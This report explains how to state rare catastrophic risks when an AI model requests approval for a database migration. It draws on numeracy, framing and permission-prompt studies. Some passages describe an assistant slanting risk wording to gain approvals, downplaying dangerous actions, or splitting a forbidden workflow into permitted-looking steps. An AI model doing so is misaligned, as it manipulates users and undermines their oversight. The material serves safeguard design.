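A quarter of adults score at Level 1 or below in numeracy, with national shares ranging from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile. The survey measures general numeracy, so it doesn't show how many people can compare 0.1% with 0.01%. But percentages that small are uncommon, and anyone writing for the public should expect many readers to struggle with them. The gap between readers may also be growing. According to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024), the top 10% have improved while the lowest-scoring 10% have declined in most countries.

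### What changes with numeracy

In 2006, the psychologist Ellen Peters and her colleagues published four experiments on numeracy and decisions. In one, students chose between two chances of drawing a red bean. According to the British Psychological Society's magazine The Psychologist, seeing more red beans swayed the less numerate students even though the odds were poorer, and general intelligence didn't explain the difference. Focusing on the number of red beans rather than the odds is an example of denominator neglect. The less numerate participants were also more susceptible to framing.

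FORRT's *Numeracy and Decision Making*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, describes a 2022 replication as mixed. When the researchers split participants into more and less numerate groups, they again found the effects involving framing and the beans. Whether they found another effect, concerning frequencies and percentages, depended on how they analysed the numeracy scores.

More numerate people may be less swayed by framing because they restate the numbers themselves. *Numeracy and Risk Literacy* (Garcia-Retamero, Sobkow and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people made 40 choices between gambles and sure amounts, then reported their thoughts. The more numerate people more often converted a 66% chance of success into a 34% chance of failure, or a percentage into a frequency. An assistant can do these conversions for everyone by giving both frames. Using the same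 denominator for every risk also guards against the bean mistake, in which people compare the numerators and neglect the denominators.

Less numerate people seem to rely more on information other than numbers. In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin (2008) found that the frame affected less numerate people's choices beyond its effect on how they rated each option. Highly numerate people's choices followed almost entirely from their own ratings. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues report that less numerate patients tend to overestimate their own risk of disease, ask doctors fewer questions and prefer to leave decisions to them. These findings don't directly measure trust in numbers, but they suggest that a less numerate owner might approve a plan just because the assistant proposed it.

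Icon arrays can help such readers. According to Trevena and colleagues, graphs that show both affected and unaffected people reduce overestimates of risk, particularly among the less numerate. But the benefit depends on graph literacy, the ability to understand information in graphs, which the psychologists Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero have studied in several countries. Visual formats help most when a person has low numeracy but high graph literacy. People who lack both skills may do better with plain numbers, because they tend to judge a graph by features such as the height of a bar and overlook the labels. Graphs may also have little effect on how people perceive very rare risks, such as 0.2%, and plan A's chance of permanent loss is half that.

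### When good number skills don't help

Highly numerate people can read too much into numbers. Peters, Fennema and Tiede (2018), in *The loss‐bet paradox*, studied accountants, actuaries and members of the public. The more numerate people were more likely to rate a numerically worse bet, which added a small loss, as better than one with the same chance of winning and no loss. One explanation is that the small loss gives numerate people something to compare the prize with, which makes the prize look larger.

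In *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019) repeated the 1979 study behind prospect theory. They found that the choices standard economic theory can't explain became more common as numerical ability rose, so numeracy evidently doesn't guarantee that people weigh risks consistently.

A numerate owner might also rely too much on averages. In the experiment with 40 gambles, more numerate people more often chose the option with the higher average payoff. That is sensible when the choice is between $50 for certain and an even chance of $400. For the migration, choosing by the average favours plan A, despite its higher chance of ruin.

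### A Dutch test of format and health literacy

*Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* (van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments that tested whether format matters more for people with weaker skills. The women, who had never had breast cancer, imagined choosing a treatment for it after surgery. The researchers divided them by health literacy, the ability to understand and use health information, which is related to numeracy but broader.

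In the first experiment, 219 women saw ten-year survival rates for three treatment options in a well-designed block of text, a bar graph or an icon array. The format did not significantly affect their understanding or their choice. Of the women who saw the text, 62% chose the most intensive treatment, compared with 56% for the bar graph and 68% for the icon array. Women with higher health literacy understood the gist better, but their choices did not differ significantly from those of other women.

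In the second experiment, 282 women saw the side effects in one of five formats, and again the format did not significantly affect understanding or choice. With one format, a picture without descriptions of the side effects, women with low health literacy felt better informed than women with high health literacy, but they did not understand the side effects significantly better. An owner who says she feels informed may therefore still have misread the risk.

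The experiments were large enough to detect medium-sized effects but not small ones. Some groups were also too small to show reliably whether pictures help women with low health literacy more than other women. In each group of the first experiment, more than 80% of women answered all the gist questions correctly, leaving little room for improvement. The results suggest that changing the format won't make up for weak skills and that carefully organised plain text can work as well as a picture, but they don't prove that format is unimportant.

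### Test, infer, ask or treat everyone alike?

If the assistant used a numeracy test to choose a format for the owner, her score would be imprecise because the test is short. These tests were built to compare groups in research. On a common measure of how well a test's questions agree with each other, the Schwartz, Lipkus and four-question Berlin tests scored between 0.52 and 0.59 in the Berlin sample, below the usual target of 0.7. People also reacted badly to one health literacy test that van Strien-Knippenberg and colleagues tried out, because it felt like a maths test. An owner who has just got a test question wrong may be less willing to ask what "10 in 10,000" means. The assistant would also need to test her graph literacy before deciding whether to send a picture.

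An assistant could infer the owner's numeracy from conversation instead of testing her, but there seems to be little evidence on how well AI systems can do this. An owner who replies "is that a lot?" may be bad with numbers, or she may just be busy. Her background is a poor guide too. The OECD found that men scored 10 points higher than women in numeracy on average, but the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) was 58 points. If both sexes' scores follow bell curves with that spread, a randomly chosen woman will outscore a randomly chosen man about 45% of the time. An assistant that simplified its messages for women would often be wrong, and it would be demeaning even when it was right. The owner also couldn't correct a wrong guess unless she knew the assistant had made one.

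Letting her choose is more respectful, but people don't always choose the format they understand best. Trevena and colleagues report that people often like pie charts, which they understand poorly, and often dislike tables, which they understand well. Preference may also reflect confidence more than skill. In *Words and numbers* (Fallon, Bargary and colleagues, 2024), 203 medical and journalism students chose between percentages, frequencies and icon arrays. Those who preferred frequencies rated their own mathematical ability lower (4 out of 7, compared with 5 for the others), but the groups scored similarly on a numeracy test. The test was too easy to reveal much, since the median in every group was 6 out of 6. However, some research finds that people understand a risk slightly better in the format they prefer, so offering a choice between accurate formats is reasonable.

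The remaining option, which seems the best default, is to send everyone the same layered message, with the essential facts at the top and more detail below. Trevena and colleagues describe a review of 25 trials of computer-based decision aids in which tailoring was linked to lower knowledge. The tailoring in those trials was superficial, so better methods might work, but a personalised message is not necessarily clearer. A standard message is also easier for other people to check. If the assistant can change the format for each owner, it can learn which format gets the most approvals.

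The owner may read only the first layer of a layered message. "Most migrations go well, and about 8 in 100 have a problem" is accurate and easy to read, but it omits the possible loss of her business. The first layer therefore has to include permanent loss and its count, and should be simplified by shortening sentences and doing the arithmetic for her. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that less numerate people often misread numbers, but replacing the count with a probability word would have the drawbacks already described.

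### The same risk for two owners

Here is the risk of permanent loss written for an owner who finds numbers difficult:

"Permanent loss means that nobody can get your records back. It would cost about £2 million and close your business.

If 10,000 shops like yours migrated now, 10 would lose all their records during the move or in the 60 days after it. The other 9,990 would keep theirs.

If 10,000 shops all test the backup first, 1 loses all its records and 9,999 keep them. Without the test, 10 would lose them, so the test saves the records of 9 shops out of 10,000. It would cost you £4,000.

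These numbers are estimates. I am 95% certain that the true number of shops is between 5 and 18 if they migrate now. If they test first, I am 95% certain that it is between 0 and 6.

An owner who is comfortable with numbers could have the same facts in a table:

| Permanent loss of all records, during the migration or within 60 days | Migrate now | Test the backup first |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated losses per 10,000 shops like yours | 10 (0.1%) | 1 (0.01%) |
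| Range with 95% certainty | 5 to 18 | 0 to 6 |
| Shops that keep their records | 9,990 | 9,999 |
| Cost of the test | none | £4,000 |
| Cost of a permanent loss | £2 million, which closes the business | £2 million, which closes the business |

"Nobody can recover the records after a permanent loss. Testing first prevents 9 losses per 10,000 shops (0.09 percentage points)."

The table is quicker to scan and adds percentages, but both versions contain the same risks, costs, time window and uncertainty.

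The assistant can send everyone the plain version with the table underneath, so it doesn't have to decide which owner it is writing to. It can switch the order if an owner asks.

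## Assembling the risk statement in a request for approval

An assistant can get every count and range right and still fail the shop owner by leaving out one part of the statement or putting it where she won't read it. It can avoid this by building every full request in the same order:

1. Name the decision and the alternatives, including leaving things as they are, with the price of each.
2. List the outcomes from worst to mildest, using the same list for every plan.
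3. Put the catastrophe straight after the options, in the message itself. It shouldn't sit behind a link or below a button that the owner can press first.
4. Write every probability as a count out of the same round number.
5. State the period that the counts cover, and the baseline.
6. Give a range for the counts that matter most, and say how certain it is. If no estimate exists, say so.
7. Add the gist, naming what she would gain and give up under each plan.
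8. Say what she can undo, until when and at what cost.

For the last step, suppose also that the owner can cancel the migration until the switch-over on Sunday night, and that her supplier will stop supporting the old database in six months.

### A poor statement and a corrected one

Every figure in this request is accurate:

> Your database is ready to upgrade. 99.9% of migrations keep every record, and starting now saves you the £4,000 cost of a backup test. About 1 in 14 shops has a brief outage. Serious data problems are very unlikely, and a backup exists. You can press "Approve" or "Remind me later".

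The corrected version follows the eight steps:

> You can migrate your database now, test the backup first and then migrate (£4,000), or stay for now on the old database, which your supplier will stop supporting in six months. The worst outcome I have figures for is permanent loss of your orders, customer details, stock lists and accounts, which would cost about £2 million and close the business. Of every 10,000 shops like yours, during the move and the 60 days after it, 10 lose all their records and 9,990 keep them if they migrate now; 1 loses them and 9,999 keep them if they test first; and 2 lose them and 9,998 keep them if they stay on the old database for the same period. A long outage costs about £60,000 and happens to 90 shops in 10,000 that migrate now and 19 in 10,000 that test first. A short outage costs about £3,000 and happens to 700 and 380. The other 9,200 and 9,600 shops have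 no problems. I have no outage figures for the old database. These counts are estimates from the supplier's records, which you can open here. I am 95% certain that the true number of permanent losses in 10,000 is between 5 and 18 if you migrate now, and between 0 and 6 if you test first. The move could also expose your customers' details, and I have no reliable estimate of that risk. The chance of losing everything is small whichever you choose, and testing first cuts it to about a tenth of what it is if you migrate now. Testing first is the better choice if protecting the business matters most to you, and migrating now is better if you would rather keep the £4,000 and accept the larger chance. Staying only postpones the choice. You can cancel free of charge until 10 p.m. on Sunday, but you can't get the £4,000 back once the test has started. After the switch-over, the only way back is the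 backup, and nobody will have tried to restore it unless you test it first. I won't start until you reply "migrate", "test" or "stay".

The poor version gives the owner one plan to approve now or later, and mentions the backup test only as a cost she can avoid. The corrected version gives her three options and a reply for each. It also shows what the £4,000 buys, so she can compare the price with the benefit.

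"Serious data problems" could mean anything from a few missing photographs to the end of the business. The corrected version specifies what she would lose and puts that loss before the outages, which are more common but survivable.

She also can't compare "99.9%", "1 in 14" and "very unlikely", because each is in a different format. She could also misread phrases like "very unlikely". Kejriwal (2026) reports in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of 80%, while people take it to mean 65%. Giving each risk as a count out of 10,000 avoids both problems.

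The poor version gives no time period, so an owner who found a damaged record in the fifth week couldn't tell whether the figures covered it. It also omits a baseline, a range, and the fact that the backup is untested.

### When the assistant describes its own plan

The poor statement would steer the owner towards migrating now, even though all its figures are true. The assistant could learn to write such statements without its developers intending it. For example, if they reward it for finishing tasks, it could learn that "99.9% keep every record" gets approvals faster than a count of ruined shops.

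Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, used a scripted chatbot to give 1,648 people classic decision problems, including a version of the disease problem. The framing of the options affected people's choices, and so did presenting one option as the status quo. Some of these effects were stronger when people first had to work through a demanding exchange about musicians' fees and ratings. The owner may be just as tired if the request arrives at the end of a long discussion of disk formats. But because the chatbot followed a script, the study can't show how a model would frame a risk without one.

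The effect also varies between problems. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), a chatbot presented one way of dividing a budget as the status quo, which raised the share of people choosing it from 14% to 51%. The same tactic did not significantly change choices between moderate-risk and high-risk investments, a problem closer to the owner's decision.

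The largest effects on a financial choice come from a chatbot that openly promoted one option. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two providers of the same virtual index fund. Because of the fees, one provider left the investor with more money however the index moved. Compared with no advice, a chatbot that promoted the better provider raised the share of people choosing it by 23.6 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse provider lowered that share by 29.3 points. The chatbot was just as influential when people knew it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. An assistant should still disclose that it proposed the migration, but the owner can't rely on the disclosure to protect her.

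A model can also slant a text during an ordinary task such as summarizing. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries framed the product more positively.

AI advice doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a study of 572 people, some participants talked with ChatGPT-5.5 about how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Neither that conversation nor one with another person changed the amount. But the decision was about generosity and involved no danger to the person making it.

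None of these experiments varied the format of a very small probability, so they don't show how far an assistant could steer the owner with "0.1%" instead of "10 in 10,000". The statin trial described earlier is more direct evidence on number formats. There is no obvious reason the same sentence would lose its effect when a model writes it.

### Taking the choice of format away from the assistant

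The simplest safeguard is a fixed template. The owner, her supplier or the assistant's developer sets the headings, their order and the denominator in advance, and the assistant only fills in the entries. Ordinary software can then reject a request if a field is empty or the outcomes don't add up to the denominator. In the corrected statement, 10 + 90 + 700 + 9,200 = 10,000. If the assistant left out the 10 permanent losses, the total would be 9,990 and the software could reject the request.

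The template should also require benefits and harms to be stated in the same format. If the assistant gives the losses the test prevents as a count, it must also give the remaining losses as a count. It must state all costs in pounds.

The request should also state each count both ways, as in "10 lose all their records and 9,990 keep them". This may help the assistant as well as the owner. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 high-stakes scenarios, stating each probability as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. The advice ("yes", "no" or "uncertain") changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, mostly to or from "uncertain". Only 0.6% of cases flipped between "yes" and "no".

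The researchers then tried two remedies on three of the models:

| What the model received | Advice that changed with the wording |
|---|---|
| One framing, in conversational language | 34.2% |
| One framing, with an instruction to look past it | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities, stated together | 6.7% |

The last figure is about as low as it could be, since the models gave different advice 7.1% of the time when they received the same wording twice. An assistant that reads "99.9% success" in a supplier's brochure should therefore also write down the 0.1% chance of failure before making a recommendation. Requiring both numbers is also likely to work better than telling the assistant to be neutral. But consistent advice can still be bad, and the study tested only probabilities from 20% to 80%.

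The evidence that a second framing helps people is weaker. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, let 198 students open cards with more information before choosing between a safe and a risky option. Some cards described what the options would save and others what they would lose. In decisions made after opening at most one card, the share of safe choices differed by 19 percentage points between gain and loss wording. After more cards, there was no clear difference. But the students chose how many cards to open, and they all saw the gain scenarios first, so the cards may not be the reason for this pattern. DeKay's experiment with complete descriptions, discussed earlier, is better evidence.

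A recommendation can steer the owner more directly than any format. The permission prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describe the action without recommending approval, and the template can do the same. The owner can still ask for the assistant's opinion after reading the facts.

A template can't stop the assistant from slightly distorting the numbers. If it writes 6 in 10,000 instead of 10 in 10,000 and adjusts the number of clean migrations to match, the statement still passes every format check. The owner or a separate system therefore needs access to the records behind the estimate.

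### What deserves an interruption

The corrected statement is several times as long as the poor one and takes a minute or two to read. The owner will probably read it when a decision could close her business, but not if the assistant sends her similar statements 40 times a day.

People who work with AI agents already skip much shorter prompts. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

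This inattention may grow with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code from AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that habit played a part, though they may also have had good reason to trust the agents more. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. An assistant shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that the owner accepts the risks.

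Current products offer little help. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the main alternative to approving actions one by one is often an automatic reviewer that users have little or no control over. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identified one approach, screening actions by risk, that is claimed to combine few prompts with high security, but found no product that used it.

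*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For the shop, with an invented limit of £500, the rule could look like this:

| Action | Example | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|
| She can undo it, and a mistake would cost less than £500 | Renaming a product category | A line in a weekly summary |
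| She can undo it, but a mistake could cost more | Changing prices across the shop | Two or three sentences, with the likely cost and how to reverse it |
| She can't undo it, or it could close the business | Migrating the live database | The full statement |

The owner should set the limit, because an assistant that sorts its own actions could save time by classifying a dangerous one as minor. When the assistant isn't sure, it should choose the fuller message. It also has to add up the risks of repeated actions, since 120 small risks can amount to a large one.

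### A model of how often to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of confirmations as a scheduling problem. An agent carries out a plan of many steps, and one error spoils every step after it. Each check takes up the user's time, but a late check leaves more steps to search and repeat. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish is:

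T(i, j) = C + P × R(j) + Σ Q(m) × (D + F + W + R(m − 1))

C is the time the check takes, and P is the chance that all the steps since the last check are correct. R(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j. Q(m) is the chance that the first error is at step m, and the sum covers every step from i + 1 to j. D is the time to find the error, F the time to explain the correction, and W the time to redo steps m to j. The model works backwards from the end of the plan to find the checkpoints that take the least time in total.

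Suppose a plan has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. The agent finishes without an error only about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). If step 2 goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With another check after step 5, it has to redo four.

In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, the model's checkpoints reduced the average time per task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

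The assistant could use this model for routine parts of the migration, such as copying tables and comparing totals, but it would be a poor guide to the switch-over. The model counts only time, and it assumes that the user can recognise an error and the agent can redo the step. If the switch-over causes a permanent loss, checking afterwards is too late. The model would also assign little value to stopping before the switch-over, because it so rarely fails. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For the shop, that would mean a full risk statement before every switch-over.

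### A test of approval prompts

An assistant can also mislead the owner by asking about one harmless-looking step at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient and the tool are permitted, but approving it would break the user's rule.

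The researchers split 80 unpaid volunteers between four versions of an approval prompt and had each person judge 12 requests, half of them forbidden, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
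| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for forbidden requests was 7.9 percentage points lower among people who saw the consequence than among people who saw the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Each version had only 20 reviewers, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. People may also be less alert in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are forbidden.

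The study tested whether people could spot forbidden actions. Each request had a right answer and none involved probabilities, so the study can't show that stating the consequence would help the owner weigh a 10 in 10,000 chance against £4,000. It does suggest that "Run the migration script?" would be a poor request, because it leaves out what she needs to know.

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, stating the consequence made no difference. People approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests whether they saw the log or the stated consequence. The assistant may therefore need to spell out each step of a linked risk, such as records and a backup on the same disk.

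Hossain and colleagues also took the consequence from an independent record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account, and linked it to the evidence. They recommend a new check if the details of an action change after the user has reviewed it. For example, if the owner approves a migration on Friday and the assistant switches to a different server on Saturday, the assistant needs to ask her again.

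## Testing whether the decision-maker weighed the risk correctly

Even a carefully written warning can fail in ways its writer didn't foresee. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* describes a medicine leaflet that showed a pregnant woman inside a red circle with a slash through it. Some readers understood that pregnant women should avoid the medicine, but others thought it was a contraceptive. The shop owner's reply of "migrate" or "test" won't reveal a mistake like that, so the people who design these requests have to decide what counts as success and then test the requests.

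### Measures that disagree

A risk statement can do well on any of these measures and still leave the owner with a poor decision.

| Measure | Question | How a poor decision could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Can she repeat "10 in 10,000"? | She thinks it means ten of her own records |
| Comprehension | Can she explain what may happen under each plan? | She understands the figures but panics |
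| Calibrated risk perception | Does plan A (migrate now) seem about ten times as dangerous as plan B (test the backup first)? | She forgets that plan B costs £4,000 |
| Satisfaction | Did she find the message clear and helpful? | She liked it because it was reassuring |
| Confidence | Is she sure of her choice? | She is sure because she misread it |
| Approval rate | How many owners say yes? | The message hid the danger |
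| Choice consistent with values | Does the choice fit what she cares about? | She guessed and was lucky |

The final experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* shows that comprehension, perceived clarity and preference can give different results. It gave 2,500 people one of five versions of a risk result. People who saw survival figures on a visual scale were less likely to give the correct count out of 10,000 than people who read about deaths in plain text. Yet people's ratings of clarity and of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the versions, so readers apparently didn't notice that they had understood less. When people ranked all five versions, they clearly preferred the visual scales to the text, although most of the scales did not clearly improve comprehension. In the same survey, 63% wanted a tool like this to lean towards persuading people,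 so a slanted message might score well on satisfaction.

The approval rate is the easiest measure to collect but the most dangerous to optimise. A committee of the National Academies rejected the idea that risk communication succeeds when people accept the communicator's views. By that standard, an assistant that deceived someone into approving its plan would have communicated well.

### A test of warnings about chatbots

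Trust and confidence can also change independently. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on warnings about using language models for health questions. Of the 500 American adults in the experiment, 116 saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and some people also read how language models produce such errors. Everyone then looked at the same five scripted health conversations and answered questions about trust and confidence.

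| Average rating (1 to 5) | Disclaimer only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Confidence did not change significantly. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear effect on trust or confidence. In their written comments, many people said they would be cautious and check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

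The effects depended on AI literacy, measured with two factual questions. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about AI trusted the models most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among people with low AI literacy, bringing it closer to that of better-informed people. Only people with high AI literacy became more confident after reading the cards, while people who dislike analytical thinking became less confident. These comparisons were exploratory.

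Zhou and colleagues interpret the fall in trust as a correction, which is plausible for people who had trusted the models without understanding them. But the experiment didn't measure whether anyone then used a model more wisely. Confidence was a single self-rating, and a lower rating could be an improvement for someone who had been wrongly sure. Becoming more suspicious of the assistant would help the owner only if she also learned what to check, such as whether anyone has ever restored the backup.

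### Weinstein and Sandman's criteria

Weinstein and Sandman (1993), in *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages*, proposed seven criteria for judging a message that explains the size of a risk, and illustrated them with a test of messages about radon in homes. The right-hand column applies the criteria to the shop.

| Criterion | What to check |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Do owners understand the content? |
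| Agreement | Do they accept the message's recommendation or interpretation? |
| Dose–response consistency | Do owners who face a higher chance of permanent loss see more danger, or do more about it? |
| Hazard–response consistency | Do they see more danger in a greater hazard than in a lesser one, such as a failed migration compared with a broken till? |
| Uniformity | Do owners who face the same risk respond alike? |
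| Audience evaluation | Do they find the message helpful, accurate and clear? |
| Types of failure | When the message fails, does it fail in the less harmful way? |

Two of these criteria need changing for a request for approval. Agreement makes sense for radon, which has an official action level, but the owner's request has no correct answer for her to agree with. Uniformity should apply to owners' beliefs about the risk, not to their choices. If a wealthy owner and one who lives off her shop always made the same choice, the message might be pushing them both toward it.

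The last criterion is particularly useful for tail risks, because two messages that mislead the same number of people can do very different amounts of harm. A message that frightens the owner unnecessarily may cost her £4,000, while one that wrongly reassures her may contribute to the loss of a £2 million business.

None of the seven criteria directly asks whether the choice fits the person's values.

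### Informed choice

Researchers who study patient decision aids ask whether patients weighed the risks correctly, but they haven't agreed on how to test this. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, examined 16 systematic reviews and found no two identical definitions of the same concept. A common definition requires a choice to be informed, to fit the person's values and to be carried out, but researchers often measure only whether it was informed. In one of the reviews, 36 of 49 trials measured knowledge, but only 12 measured whether choices fitted values.

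The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, a widely used questionnaire, combines knowledge, attitude and behaviour. In the version in *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a woman marks six statements about a pregnancy scan as true, false or "I do not know". Four correct answers count as good knowledge. She then rates the scan on four scales, such as frightening to not frightening, and her total shows whether her attitude is positive, neutral or negative. The researchers also measure whether she deliberated and whether she had the scan.

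The pass mark is a judgement, so the share of people who count as "informed" depends partly on the tester. *Choosing between Higher and Lower Resolution Microarrays* required five correct answers out of seven, while the original questionnaire used a midpoint of 4.5 out of eight. In a similar quiz for the owner, four out of six would be a poor rule, because she could pass without knowing that the migration might close her business. She should have to answer the question about closure correctly, whatever her total.

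Studies of prenatal tests show that accepting or declining a test doesn't prove that a person understood the choice. In *Routinization of prenatal screening with the non-invasive prenatal test*, 76.8% of women who accepted a test made an informed choice, compared with 59.6% of those who declined. In *Impact on informed choice of offering antenatal sickle cell and thalassaemia screening*, most women liked the idea of screening and had it, but only 30.6% made an informed choice, because few knew enough about it.

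People can also understand an option, dislike it and still agree to it. *Offering non‐invasive prenatal testing as part of routine clinical service* found that 17 of the 197 women it analysed had good knowledge, had thought about the decision and had a negative attitude to the test, but took it anyway. No woman with the same knowledge, deliberation and attitude refused it. The questionnaire can't show whether the 17 felt pressure, had changed their minds or disliked the test but wanted the result. The owner might approve a migration she dislikes because her supplier is about to end support for the old database.

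*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review of 209 trials, found that people who used decision aids were probably 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values. The counts in *Evidence Profile Q1*, from the Canadian nurses' association RNAO, work out at about 45% with an aid and 28% without, so more than half of the choices made with an aid still didn't meet that standard. The aids also made people's perceptions of risk much more accurate, but regret was about the same in both groups, so an owner who doesn't regret her decision may still have misunderstood the risks.

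### Teach-back

Doctors and nurses often check understanding by teach-back, in which a patient explains the information in her own words. If she gets something wrong, they explain it differently and ask again. The owner could answer three questions before her approval takes effect:

- "What is the worst thing these figures cover, and how often does it happen under each plan?"
- "What would you get for the £4,000?"
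- "What could you still undo on Monday, after the switch-over?"

A good answer to the second question is "a much smaller chance of losing everything, and fewer outages". If she answers "a guarantee that my records are safe", she thinks the action removes the risk, when it only reduces it. She might also copy "10 in 10,000" from the screen without understanding it, so the assistant could ask whether she is more likely to have a long outage or lose everything. To answer that correctly, she has to compare the counts (90 and 10).

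The assistant shouldn't be the only judge of her answers, because it may benefit from accepting vague ones. Teach-back also tests only what she understands, so she could explain both plans perfectly and still choose in a panic.

### The tenfold test

Changing the stated probability shows whether people use it to decide. Suppose the assistant's developer asks 600 shop owners to make an imaginary decision and randomly gives each of them one of three requests. The requests state that plan A causes permanent loss in 10, 100 or 1,000 of every 100,000 migrations. In all three, the backup test costs £4,000 and prevents nine in ten of these losses, and the outage figures are the same. The middle request matches the risk in the shop owner's own case, and the larger denominator keeps every count a whole number.

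By the expected-loss arithmetic used earlier, the test is worth buying at the lowest risk only for an owner who would mind losing the business as much as losing about £39 million in cash. That figure falls to £3.9 million at the middle risk and £390,000 at the highest. Few owners of a £2 million business would put the loss at £39 million, and nearly all would put it above £390,000. Most should therefore migrate now at the lowest risk and test first at the highest, while reasonable owners could choose either at the middle risk.

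The table shows four invented results, each giving the number of owners out of 200 who chose to migrate now.

| Pattern | 10 in 100,000 | 100 in 100,000 | 1,000 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound weighing | 184 | 110 | 14 |
| Probability neglect | 44 | 40 | 34 |
| Dismissal of the tail | 188 | 184 | 176 |
| Unclear | 104 | 100 | 96 |

If owners weigh the risk correctly, approval falls steeply as the danger grows. If they neglect probability, the thought of ruin leads most of them to buy the test even when the chance of ruin is tiny. If they dismiss the tail risk, most refuse the test even at a 1% chance of losing everything. In the last row, half the owners may be neglecting probability while the other half dismiss the danger, or they may all be guessing. Asking for their reasons would help distinguish these explanations.

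Looking at only one column would be misleading, because sound weighing produces almost the same approval count as dismissal at the lowest risk and a count much like that of neglect at the highest. Real results will probably fall between the patterns. For example, counts of 150, 110 and 70 would suggest that owners notice the probability but give it too little weight.

Small groups can also make a weak response look like no response. In the neglect row, approval falls by 5 percentage points between the lowest and highest risks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 13. The response is clearly too weak for a hundredfold change in risk, but the experiment can't prove it is zero.

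The COVID-19 study is the nearest real precedent. It randomly assigned people to see a 0.01%, 0.1%, 2% or 20% risk of dying if infected, then asked how worried they would be about activities such as eating in a restaurant. The researchers judged dose–response consistency to be good, but their risks covered a 2,000-fold range. The two lowest match the risks of the shop owner's plans. Compared with people's answers before the experiment, worry fell by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale at 0.1% and by 0.26 at 0.01%, a difference of only 0.08 points for a tenfold difference in risk. People might still have acted differently, since the study measured worry rather than choices. But a message can meet this criterion over a wide range of risks and still give readers little help with the comparison they need to make.

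A developer shouldn't run the tenfold test on real approvals, because some owners would base real decisions on false figures. The assistant can instead ask the owner, "How high would the chance of losing everything have to be before you paid for the test?" Her answer is only a rough guide, since she may adjust it to justify a choice she has already made.

### Swapping formats and comparing values

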